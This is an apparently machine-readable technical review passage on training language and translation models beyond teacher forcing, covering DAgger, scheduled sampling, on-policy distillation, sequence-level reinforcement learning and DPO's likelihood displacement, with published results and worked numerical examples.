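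Errors build up over a long output only if the model rarely recovers from them, and the experiments suggest several ways to make recovery more common. A model can reason again at each step, as the Qwen3 reasoning models did, or get regular access to the correct state. It can also learn from its own errors in training, which removed most of the gap in speech. Without any of these, a test that supplies a correct history is likely to overstate how well a model does on a long task. The quadratic bound is a poor forecast for a particular model because it assumes no recovery. Recovery rates differ so much between tasks that one has to measure them on each task.

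## How can a model be trained to continue from its own text?

A developer can let the model write some or all of the text during training, and correct how it continues from the prefixes it reaches. The reference doesn't show what should follow a faulty prefix, so the continuation has to come from somewhere else. In on-policy distillation, the main method today, a second model supplies it. This has made small models much better at long answers. But Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that well-tuned training on fixed text reached nearly the same accuracy with less than a tenth of the computing time.

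### Asking an expert

The basic scheme comes from imitation learning. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed data aggregation, or DAgger, which works as follows:

1. Record an expert doing the task and train a learner to copy the expert's actions.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
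3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, train a new learner on everything, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, because a poor learner would otherwise spend its time in situations that a better one never reaches. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever learner did best on separate test data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained one program to steer a car in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and another to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both.

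They also prove that, after enough rounds, at least one learner's expected damage is at most about u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps. ε is the lowest average error rate that any single learner could have had in the situations the learners reached, and u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the expert can't repair some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one for ordinary imitation.

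In text generation, the situation is the prefix, so the expert would have to supply the next token for millions of unfinished and often faulty texts, which is far too much work for people.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, did without the expert. In their method, some of the prefix comes from the model, but the target still comes from the reference. At each position in a training text, the program does three things:

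1. It computes the model's next-token distribution from the prefix so far.
2. It adds the log-probability of the reference's token at this position to the training objective.
3. It extends the prefix with the reference's token with probability r, and otherwise with a token chosen by the model.

At first the model's choices are almost random, so r starts near 1 and falls during training. One of the paper's schedules sets r = k / (k + e^(i/k)), where i counts the training steps and k controls how quickly r falls. With k = 1,000, r is 0.87 after 5,000 steps, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.04 after 10,000.

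A network was trained to write captions for 75,000 images and tested on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure overlap with captions written by people.

| Source of the prefix in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Reference and model (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Reference and random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Model only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Putting random words in the prefix instead of the model's own produced about half of the CIDEr gain and a fifth of the BLEU gain, so part of the benefit came from training on disturbed prefixes of any kind. Training failed when the whole prefix came from the model. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it hard for the model to learn the task at all, but the next objection suggests another reason.

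### The target no longer fits the prefix

Suppose the reference is "The old cats sleep". Scheduled sampling takes the target from the same position in the reference, whatever the model has put before it:

| Model's replacement | Prefix | Target | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | The old | cats | The old cats |
| "cats" for "old" | The cats | cats | The cats cats |
| "cat" for "cats" | The old cat | sleep | The old cat sleep |

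The second row teaches the model to repeat a word, and the third teaches it an agreement error.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that more data would not fix this, because a wrong distribution optimises the objective itself. His proof uses texts of two tokens. When the model supplies the first token, the reference's second token is unrelated to it, so the model learns how common each token is in second place, regardless of what came first.

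Suppose an invented language has two equally common texts, "cats sleep" and "cat sleeps". Under ordinary training, the best possible model always writes "sleep" after "cats". With r at 0.5, the target after "cats" is always "sleep" in half of the training signal, and is "sleep" or "sleeps" equally often in the other half. The optimum probability of "sleep" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a model that fits the objective perfectly makes an agreement error in a quarter of its texts. With r at 0, it makes an agreement error in half of its texts.

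Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the prefix. Such a model may well recover from its mistakes, but only because they no longer affect what it generates next. He suspects that the captioning network did well because its training stopped before reaching the optimum.

The objection does not apply if the input allows only one correct output, because the reference's next token is then right whatever the model has written so far. Bengio and colleagues also tested scheduled sampling on grammatical parsing, where most sentences have a single correct analysis, and accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1 out of 100. They could not tell whether the gain came from training on the model's own errors or from less overfitting, since they had only 40,000 training sentences.

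*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the method also has to build each prefix token by token, so it loses teacher forcing's main advantage of processing all positions at once.

### On-policy distillation

A target can fit an altered prefix only if it depends on that prefix. Another language model can provide such a target, since it computes a next-token distribution for any prefix it gets. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used this to bring the DAgger scheme to language models, with the teacher model in the role of the expert. Each training step has three parts:

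1. The student samples an output for a prompt, at a temperature of 1.
2. The teacher processes the student's output in a single pass, which yields the teacher's next-token distribution at every position.
3. The training program adjusts the student so that its own distributions at those positions move closer to the teacher's.

The teacher doesn't write anything. It does what a model does in a scoring test, except that the text comes from the student. The student minimises

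L = E[ (1/N) × Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y is the student's output and N is its length. The dot stands for all possible next tokens, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's distributions, and E means the average over prompts and sampled outputs. D is a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical. The program treats each sampled output as fixed while it adjusts the student, which makes training cheaper and more stable.

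If the student writes "The old cat", a good teacher favours "sleeps" as the next word. In the invented language, a teacher that has learned both texts gives "sleep" a probability of 1 after "cats", even if the student wrote "cats" by mistake. The student's optimal probability for "sleep" is therefore also 1, and Huszár's objection doesn't apply. However, the student inherits the teacher's faults, because it is trained to match the teacher's distribution rather than human text.

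Ordinary distillation uses the same kind of target but takes its prefixes from a fixed collection of texts, written by people or by the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues cover both methods with one parameter, λ, which is the probability that a training step uses the student's outputs instead of the fixed collection. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary distillation, and setting it to 1 gives the fully on-policy method.

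### Forward and reverse divergence

The developer also has to choose the divergence. The usual candidates are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher's distribution T and a student's distribution S over tokens v, they are

forward KL = Σ T(v) × log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, and the reverse version by the student's. Suppose that only two words can follow "The old cat", and compare two students with the teacher:

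| Model | "sleeps" | "purrs" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Student B | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Student A writes "purrs" five times as often as the teacher would, and student B hardly ever writes it. Both students have the same forward KL, but student A's reverse KL is about five times as high as student B's.

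The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere. Minimising the forward KL makes the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, including some tokens to which the teacher gives little probability. If the student minimises the reverse KL instead, it keeps to the teacher's most probable continuations, which makes its output less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

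Huszár argued in 2015 that the reverse KL is the better training objective for a model that has to produce natural-looking samples. He considered it impractical because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which a collection of human texts doesn't provide. A teacher model can assign a probability to any text, but this is only the teacher's estimate of the true probability.

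### How much it helps

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on T5, a family of models from Google. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77, 250 and 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic problems. In a more general test, where the students learned to follow instructions, the gains on two collections of unseen tasks were only 2 points and 1 point.

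All these students had gone through ordinary training first. A student has to write passably before the teacher's feedback on its text is useful.

The gain can be large when errors build up over a long answer. Quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, saves memory but slightly disturbs every next-token distribution. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced four models to fewer than three bits per weight, then repaired them in two stages, first with distillation on fixed texts and then with on-policy distillation.

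The table shows how one of these models, Qwen3-0.6B, did on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The share of correct answers is for the full set, and the other two columns are for 200 of the problems:

| Version | Reached the length limit | Ended in a repeating loop | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 12% | 27.2% |
| Quantised, after fixed texts | 95% | 70% | 10.4% |
| Quantised, after on-policy stage | 53% | 17% | 24.2% |

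For two of the models, Chen and colleagues also continued the distillation on fixed texts for as many steps as the on-policy stage. The on-policy stage gave better results in all 16 comparisons. In one, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 20.6% to 23.2% after more training on fixed texts and to 45.6% after the on-policy stage. However, the on-policy stage also rewarded correct final answers (discussed in the next section), so the change of prefixes may not explain the whole difference.

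### Extreme signals and unreliable teachers

Comparing full distributions takes a lot of memory, because a vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per answer. Many developers therefore compare only the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to each token the student wrote, and use log(p_T / p_S) as the reward for that token. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, credit this shortcut to a 2025 report from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

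Averaged over many samples, the reward equals the negative reverse KL, but single values can be extreme. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −12.6, whereas it is 0 when both give the same probability. A few such tokens can dominate a training step. Xing and colleagues therefore accept a token's reward with probability p_T / p_S, or always if the teacher's probability is higher. When they reject it, the student learns from the teacher's most probable tokens instead. Some training outputs also begin with text generated by the teacher.

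Plain on-policy distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score on three sets of competition problems from 41.3% to 46.8%. The paper's version of the method reached 49.9%.

A low probability from the teacher may also be a poor guide, because the teacher was trained mostly on competent text and now has to score continuations of confused text. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this "reversed exposure bias". They report that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. This is weak evidence, because a model's own samples have a higher average log-probability under that model than under any different model.

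In one training method, a student model writes a solution step by step while a teacher model scores each step. If the score falls too low, the program goes back to the step where the score dropped most, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from there. The training text consists of the student's flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction, so the student sees examples of recovering from its own mistakes. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 34.2% with this method and 30.8% when the program didn't go back.

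But the method did hardly better than on-policy distillation. In a direct comparison using a smaller student, it scored 33.8% against 32.9% on the same competition, and 79.0% against 79.2% on MATH-500. Even if the teacher was unreliable on the student's prefixes, avoiding those prefixes made little difference to accuracy.

### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation doesn't need a second, larger model if the developer has extra information about each training problem. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation, in which the same model is both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees extra information such as a worked solution. The student learns to match the teacher without seeing that information.

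They warn that once a solution has gone wrong, the teacher can still reinforce tokens that look plausible at that point. To prevent this, they use the teacher's distributions only for outputs that scored above average on an automatic check of the final answer, and they phase out the teacher's influence near the end of training.

The extra information can also leak. The student may learn to produce the answer without learning how to find it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CV-OPD*, looked for this in a model that answers questions about images. During training, the teacher had seen an enlarged crop of the part of the image that held the answer. On V*, a test about small details in images, training had raised accuracy from 82.2% to 89.5%. They then covered the relevant part of each image:

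| Relevant part of the image | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Blacked out | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Replaced with random noise | 42.9% | 48.7% |

They conclude that the distilled model had learned a shortcut. Support for this is weak because V* has only 191 questions, so the differences amount to 2 and 11 questions, and the model was already right more than 40% of the time without the evidence before distillation. Their remedy adds a second teacher that is given an irrelevant crop, and trains the student to differ from that teacher. This raised the average over six image benchmarks from 75.9% to 78.2%, so the extra teacher was useful even if leakage was not the main problem.

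### Can fixed text do as well?

Xie and colleagues suspected that many comparisons had favoured on-policy distillation because researchers had not tuned the alternative, training on fixed text. They found that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was about five times higher for fixed-text training than for on-policy training. Using the same rate for both therefore puts one method at a disadvantage. For one model, the learning rate alone changed the results of fixed-text training by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers added another 6.5 to 7 points to fixed-text training, but no more than 1.6 points to on-policy training.

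They re-ran four published comparisons, known by the names Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, with separately tuned learning rates and only correct teacher answers. The table gives the lead of on-policy distillation in points:

| Comparison | Published lead | Lead after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On-policy distillation still leads in every row, but by much less. For TCOD, most of the lead disappeared before any tuning. The published score for fixed-text training was 28.8, but Xie and colleagues got 65.7 when they first reran the training.

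In their own experiments, they combined several specialist models, for instance in mathematics and in using software tools, into one general model. Tuned training on fixed text and on-policy distillation both recovered nearly all of the specialists' gains. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the on-policy runs took 383 and 416 hours of processor time, and the fixed-text runs took 26 and 18. These figures exclude the processor time needed to generate the teacher's texts, which only has to be done once.

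Students and specialists in these experiments came from the same original model, so the student's text was probably close to the teacher's from the start. One would expect a bigger mismatch, and a bigger advantage for on-policy training, with a larger teacher. When Xie and colleagues paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter specialists, the opposite happened:

| Training | Gains recovered, mixed tasks | Gains recovered, agent tasks | Change on other tasks, mixed | Change on other tasks, agent |
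|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 92.5% | 99.3% | −9.2 points | −14.8 points |
| On-policy | 77.4% | 73.3% | −2.3 points | −3.3 points |

The on-policy student learned less of the new skills but kept more of its old ones, so a developer who cares about the old skills may still find the extra computing time worthwhile.

This also matters for the 16 comparisons by Chen and colleagues, who gave both methods the same learning rate. For fixed texts, that rate was only about a seventh of the one they had used in the first stage of repair, which may have held the fixed-text training back. But running its mathematics phase two or three times as long brought almost no further gain, and tuning seems unlikely to explain all of a 22-point lead.

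Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, offer an account of when exposure bias matters. They call a point in a text a bridge if the next token has to be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and a garden if several tokens will do, such as "excellent" or "great". To measure a token's risk, they suppose it replaces the teacher's choice at one prefix while the teacher writes everything else. The risk is the resulting increase in the student's average divergence from the teacher, divided by how often the teacher reaches that prefix. They prove an upper limit on exposure bias that depends mainly on each token's risk multiplied by the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for it. A student can therefore differ considerably from its teacher in gardens without much harm.

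This suggests a way to reduce exposure bias with fixed prefixes. The student can learn from the teacher's whole distribution (a soft label) or from a single token that the teacher chose (a hard label). A soft label preserves variety where many tokens are acceptable, but it leaves some probability on harmful tokens where few are acceptable. A hard label removes that probability but loses the variety, so the method combines the two. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the average score over four reasoning benchmarks was 51.9% with soft labels, 52.5% with hard labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture. A version that adjusts the hard-label part for risk reached 55.2%.

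The student trained on the fixed mixture also did 1.43% better on average than one trained by on-policy distillation, with about a tenth of the compute. The researchers trained both under identical settings. If those included the learning rate, this comparison may have been unfair to the on-policy method, just as other comparisons were unfair to fixed text. The two approaches can be combined, since mixed labels also improved on-policy training.

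The student with mixed labels matched the teacher less closely than the student with soft labels did on the teacher's texts, but it matched more closely on the students' own texts and gave better answers. A test that compared the two students only on the teacher's texts would therefore have ranked the worse one higher.

### The gap before and after training

None of these studies tested the same items by both scoring and generation, before and after on-policy training. Della Libera and colleagues come close with their speech models. They kept the task the same, and training without teacher forcing removed most of the gap between the models' results with clean prefixes and with their own.

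For language models, the nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used both kinds of test but on different questions. For the scoring test, they compared the likelihoods of the answer options in nine sets of multiple-choice questions. For generation, they let the model write solutions to MATH-500. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B at 2.79 bits per weight:

| Version | Multiple choice, by scoring | MATH-500, written |
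|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| Quantised by simple rounding | 35.5% | 0% |
| After distillation on fixed texts | 49.3% | 19.6% |
| After on-policy stage | 51.8% | 45.6% |

After the first repair, the model had 90% of its original score on multiple choice and 36% on written mathematics. The 90% overstates the recovery, because before the repair the rounded model solved no written problems but still scored 35.5% on multiple choice, about what guessing would score. Measured from that level, the first repair restored 72% of the lost multiple-choice score and 36% of the lost written score. After the on-policy stage, the shares were 86% and 84%, which reduced the gap from 36 points to 2. At 1.88 bits per weight, the gap was 40 points before the on-policy stage and 21 after it.

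The on-policy stage included practice in mathematics, which would improve the written results more than the multiple-choice ones. Practice alone doesn't explain the change, since further training on fixed texts with the same problems brought this model only to 23.2%. But the rewards for correct answers may have contributed, and multiple-choice questions about general knowledge are a poor match for written mathematics. The figures are therefore good evidence that scoring failed to detect most of the damage to long answers, but weaker evidence that changing the prefixes repaired it.

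## How can a model be trained on the quality of whole outputs?

On-policy distillation corrects a model token by token. A developer can also let the model finish a text, score the whole text, and adjust the model to make high-scoring texts more probable. In translation, such training has raised BLEU by between a fraction of a point and seven points. But in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) found that giving every translation the same score produced almost the same small gain as scoring translations by quality. DPO, which needs less compute, trains on fixed pairs of finished texts. It can strengthen a model's preference for the better text in a pair over the worse one, while making the model less likely to write the better text.

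### Rewarding a finished text

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized ordinary training for showing the model only reference prefixes and for targeting the right next token, although people judge a translation or a summary as a whole. A developer can't train directly on BLEU instead, because training has to calculate how a slight change in a probability would change the result, and BLEU depends only on which words the model outputs.

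Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. The model samples a complete text, and a program gives it a score, called the reward. Ranzato and colleagues used an algorithm called REINFORCE, which resembles ordinary training except that the target is the sampled token instead of the reference's token, and the training program multiplies each adjustment by the actual reward minus the expected reward. If a translation scores 30 and the expected score was 25, all its tokens become more probable. If it scores 20, all of them become less probable, including the good ones.

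This fails with an untrained model, which chooses almost at random among some 10,000 words at each step and practically never writes anything that earns a reward. MIXER, the method that Ranzato and colleagues propose, therefore starts with ordinary training and then hands over each text to the model from the end:

1. Train on the reference's tokens throughout, for several passes over the data.
2. Let the model write the last two or three tokens of each text, and train that part with the reward. Keep ordinary training for the rest.
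3. Extend the model's part by another two or three tokens and train again. Repeat until the model writes the whole text.

These are the results with greedy choice. ROUGE-2, the measure for summaries, counts how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
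| German to English | BLEU | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods with beam search. But the gains depended on which measure was used as the reward. The BLEU score for summaries rose from 8.2 to 9.3 when the reward was BLEU, but fell to 5.8 when it was ROUGE-2.

### Comparing several samples

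Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sample many translations of each sentence and compare them with one another. They minimise the risk, which is the average loss over everything the model might write:

risk = Σ P(y | x) × loss(y)

Here x is the source sentence and y a possible translation. The loss is low if y resembles the reference, and in most of their experiments it was the negative of a sentence's BLEU score. Adding up all possible translations is infeasible. The program therefore draws up to 100 samples, includes the reference, removes duplicates and replaces P with shares that add up to 1 within this set:

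Q(y) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

The next table shows one update. The losses and starting shares come from an example by Shen and colleagues. α is 1, and the average loss at the start is −0.50. The update raises or lowers each candidate's log-probability in proportion to its share times its advantage, which is the average loss minus the candidate's own loss.

| Candidate | Loss | Share before | Advantage | Push | Share after |
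|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.20 | +0.50 | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

With a step size of 5 (chosen for the example), the log-probability of A rises by 0.5 and that of B falls by 0.5. Rescaling the three probabilities to add up to 1 gives the last column, and the risk falls from −0.50 to −0.61. Candidate C is exactly average, so the step leaves it unchanged, but its share grows slightly in the rescaling because B lost more probability than A gained.

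When α is 1, a good translation to which the model assigns a very low probability has a tiny share, so training barely raises its probability. Shen and colleagues got the best results with an α of 0.005, which makes the shares nearly equal. At that setting, translations with log-probabilities of −10 and −50 have shares in a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets, by 1.4 points from English to French and by 1.6 from English to German. Two people also compared 100 Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the new system's version in 54% and 53% of cases and the old one's in 22% and 25%. (Wang and Sennrich used the same method to reduce hallucinated translations.)

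### Keeping the reference in the beam

Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, train a model specifically for beam search. Their model gives each partial text a score that isn't a probability, and the training program runs a beam search on every example. At each step, the reference's prefix has to beat the lowest-ranked candidate in the beam by at least 1. If it doesn't, the loss at that step is

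1 − (score of the reference's prefix) + (score of the lowest-ranked candidate)

For example, if the reference's prefix scores 2.0 and the lowest-ranked candidate scores 2.4, the loss is 1.4. If the reference's prefix scored 3.5, there would be no loss. At the last step, the complete reference has to outscore the best wrong candidate.

In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "a red dog runs quickly today", the beam width is 3, and the reference drops out of the beam at "runs". The program records the loss and restarts the search from "a red dog runs". The model therefore learns to rank the reference's prefix above its own wrong ones, but it gets no practice in recovering from a wrong prefix.

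With a beam width of 5, the BLEU score for putting shuffled words back in order rose from 29.8 to 33.2. For translation it rose from 24.0 to 26.4, and accuracy in grammatical parsing rose from 88.5% to 91.0%. When Wiseman and Rush also scaled the loss by how bad the wrong candidate was, as measured by BLEU, translation improved by only about 0.2 points, so most of the gain there came from training on the search.

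The benefit depends on using the same kind of search after training. In a version of the word-ordering task, a model trained with a beam width of 2 scored 30.6 with greedy choice and 30.3 with a width of 10. A model trained with a width of 11 scored 26.9 with greedy choice and 34.9 with a width of 10. Training with a width of 6 ran at about a ninth of the usual speed. The scores these models give to texts are not probabilities, so a tester can use them to rank two texts but not to work out how often sampling would produce either one.

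### Does the reward do the work?

Choshen and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of the translations a system was already most likely to produce. They trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

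A constant reward can sharpen a distribution because the model usually samples high-probability tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. In nine out of ten samples, the model draws the first token, and training raises that token's score a little. In the tenth, it draws the second token, and training lowers the first token's score by nine times as much. These changes cancel out over many samples, but a translation system encounters the same prefix only a handful of times in training, so most of its distributions become sharper.

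In simulations, REINFORCE moved the right token into first place within 100,000 steps only if that token had started in second. In the real system, when the model's first choice differed from the reference's token, that token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Choshen and colleagues conclude that this training helps only if the model is already nearly right. However, they count only the reference's token as correct, and some of the model's other choices were probably good alternative wordings.

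They also prove that minimum risk training does not, in general, maximise the expected reward, because it compares candidates only within a sample. In their counterexample, the method converges to a parameter of about 0.295, while the best value is 0.25. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two situations. In one, the system had already trained on the kind of text it was to translate, which was transcripts of talks. In the other, it had trained on different data and had to adapt to the talks. These are BLEU scores with a beam width of 5:

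| Further training | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On unfamiliar text, the constant reward sharpened the distributions more than any other method but didn't improve quality, so sharpening can't explain the 6.7-point improvement from minimum risk training. On familiar text, all the gains were small, as they were in the experiment by Choshen and colleagues. Their result may therefore only mean that the system had little left to learn. Training on reference translations still worked better where they existed (29.38 on unfamiliar text).

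*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that reinforcement learning had trouble improving stronger systems, and that one well-known system's BLEU gains did not show up in human evaluation. The two judges' favourable verdict in 2015 may therefore not hold for better systems.

Sharpening can help users even if it teaches the model nothing new. When the right token is already the most likely one, making it even more likely reduces sampling errors, although a scoring test gives the same result.

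### Answers that a program can check

Developers now train reasoning models in a similar way on mathematics and programming problems. The reward is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike BLEU, this reward doesn't favour the reference's wording, so a correct answer earns the full reward however the model reached it.

A common version of reinforcement learning draws several answers to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, much as minimum risk training compares candidates within a sample. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same value, so if a correct answer contains a faulty step, training reinforces that step too.

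If all eight answers are wrong, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right, but one that solves it in 0.1% of attempts has only a 0.8% chance. The concern about tokens that the model rarely samples also applies to whole solutions. But raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 90% is a big improvement for someone who asks only once, even if the model could already solve it sometimes.

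The on-policy stage in the repair of quantised models also used such rewards. But the checker can be wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of how wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers affect this kind of training.

### A reward for pronouns

A reward can also target a single kind of error. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* adds a reward for the German pronouns "er", "sie" and "es". A system with 600 million parameters reads an English sentence and the one before it, then samples up to ten translations. Another model scores each translation for overall quality, and each also gets a pronoun score, which is positive if the pronoun matches the reference's and negative if it doesn't. The size of the pronoun score depends on the system's confidence at that position. The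 system is then trained on the best translation as if it were a reference. The researchers call this self-training rather than reinforcement learning, because the reward only selects the training text.

All the systems in this table could read the preceding sentence. COMET and BLEU measure overall quality.

| Training | COMET | BLEU | Average pronoun score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference translations only | 81.2 | 25.6 | 0.14 |
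| Then quality score only | 80.1 | 21.6 | 0.23 |
| Then pronoun score only | 16.8 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Then both | 81.9 | 27.0 | 0.42 |

Training on the pronoun score alone almost maximised that score but destroyed the translations. Combining the pronoun score with the quality score gave the best result, 1.4 BLEU points above training on references alone. But the combined system also had more training, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

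The study doesn't show how many more pronouns the system gets right. The pronoun score partly measures confidence, and the researchers warn against reading it as accuracy. The score also gives a correct pronoun the highest probability of any token at that position, even when that probability belongs to a different token. If the system samples a correct "sie" when "es" has the highest probability, 0.7, the "sie" still earns 0.7. And since the system receives only the English version of the preceding sentence, it has no access to the German noun its pronoun has to match. Counting the correct pronouns after the system has translated the whole passage would show how many more it gets right.

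### Learning from fixed pairs

All the methods so far have to generate text during training. DPO doesn't. It needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it did as well as existing reinforcement learning methods or better, with almost no tuning. Its loss for one pair is

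loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺) ) − log( P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻) ) ] )

P is the model's current probability for a response to the prompt, and P₀ is that response's probability before this training. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as the ratio of y⁺'s probability to y⁻'s rises from its starting value, whether y⁺ becomes more probable or y⁻ becomes less probable.

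Suppose the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.10 and the dispreferred one with 0.08. With β at 0.1, two very different outcomes have the same loss:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other texts | Ratio within the pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Both become rarer | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 20 | 0.56 |
| Preferred becomes more common | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 20 | 0.56 |

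In the second row, sampling produces the preferred response only a fifth as often as before. The pair's total probability has fallen by 0.159, which has moved to texts that don't appear in the loss. A scoring test on this pair would show the same large improvement in both rows.

### Which pairs cause displacement?

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The refusal experiment described earlier is a catastrophic case. The refusal rate of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the rates of both Gemma and the Llama model fell similarly on prompts that were not in the training data.

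Displacement is worse when the two responses are alike from the model's point of view. To measure this, Razin and colleagues add up the context vectors that the model computes at every position of the preferred response, which gives a vector a. The same sum for the dispreferred response gives b. Their score, CHES, is

CHES = a · b − a · a

where the dot stands for multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If a is (2, 1), a similar b of (2, 0) gives 4 − 5 = −1, and a dissimilar b of (−1, 2) gives 0 − 5 = −5. The first pair should cause more displacement.

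They tested this by training on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in sets with higher scores and gained log-probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits between the two texts, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict displacement. In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

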